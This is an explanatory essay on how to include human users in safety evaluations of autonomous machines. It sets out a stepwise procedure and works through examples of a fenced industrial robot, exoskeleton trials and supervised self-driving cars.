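The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers guidance on testing during development. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems in which operators have little or no direct involvement. The department's website ai.mil still listed a framework for testing human-systems integration in July 2026, as a guide to what a test strategy should consider.

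The National Academies' report also advises, in its chapter on system engineering, dividing a machine's operating conditions into scenarios and setting accuracy targets for each. It warns that some assumptions behind a learned component cannot be checked before release. The chapter lists "predictable human interaction" among the things a safe design may rely on, but does not call for user trials or a user model to show that the interaction is predictable. An evaluator using the scenario method could add the user's experience and attention to each scenario, but the chapter leaves that decision to the evaluator.

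### Choosing how much of the user to include

No official document settles how much of the user to model, so an evaluator needs a way to decide. The procedure below starts with the simplest representation of the user and adds detail only when it is needed to reach a verdict.

1. List the users and the possible harms. Include novices, experienced users, people with relevant disabilities and anyone who maintains the machine.
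2. For each harm, look for a bound on user behaviour within which the machine stays safe and can still do its job.
3. Check that users stay within the bound with this machine, both when they first use it and after practice, and when something goes wrong.
4. If no workable bound exists, or if users exceed it, change the machine or add the user dynamics that affect the verdict. Validate any new user model with people who did not help to build it.
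5. Publish the assumptions with the verdict, monitor them after release, and repeat the evaluation when the machine or its users change.

An evaluator can find which user dynamics matter by varying one part of the user model at a time. If a car stays safe whether the driver takes 0.2 or 3 seconds to respond, the evaluation doesn't need a better model of reaction time. If the car becomes unsafe at 1.8 seconds, the evaluator needs evidence about how many drivers are slower than that and what slows them down. The evaluator also needs to vary several parts together, because a harmless delay may become unsafe when the user responds more strongly.

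Publishing the assumptions behind a safety evaluation makes it easier to see when its conclusion no longer applies. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series, that a safety case is useful only in its intended context and should make clear what it does not guarantee.

An industrial robot behind a fence is the easiest case. For workers outside, the bound is that nobody can reach the robot while it moves, so the evaluator does not need to know what they think or how they react, but does need to check the gate. If a worker walks through it at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to stop, the gate must be at least 0.8 metres beyond the robot's reach. People may also disable the gate switch to save time, so the manufacturer should make the switch difficult to disable and inspect installations for disabled switches. Maintenance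 inside the fence needs a separate evaluation, because the bound does not hold for a worker who is already inside.

A safety evaluation of an exoskeleton has to represent the user in several ways. Bench tests can address burns and electric shock, and a torque limit can address some joint injuries if it is set for the weakest intended wearer. But whether a wearer falls depends on how their balance responds to the motor, so the evaluator has to model that response or measure it directly. In trials, testers should interrupt the torque at different points in a stride, with a harness to catch the wearer, and they should include intended patients as well as healthy volunteers. They should repeat the trials after wearers have practiced for weeks, because by then wearers may have come to rely on the motor.

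For a car that drives itself under supervision, the evaluator could first assume that the driver does nothing, or presses the wrong pedal as one Volvo participant did. If the car is not safe under that assumption, its safety depends on how quickly drivers notice a failure and take over after months of uneventful use. A short trial with new drivers cannot measure this, so the manufacturer would have to test experienced users with surprise failures in a simulator, monitor drivers after release, and restrict the automation to conditions where even slow drivers have time to respond.
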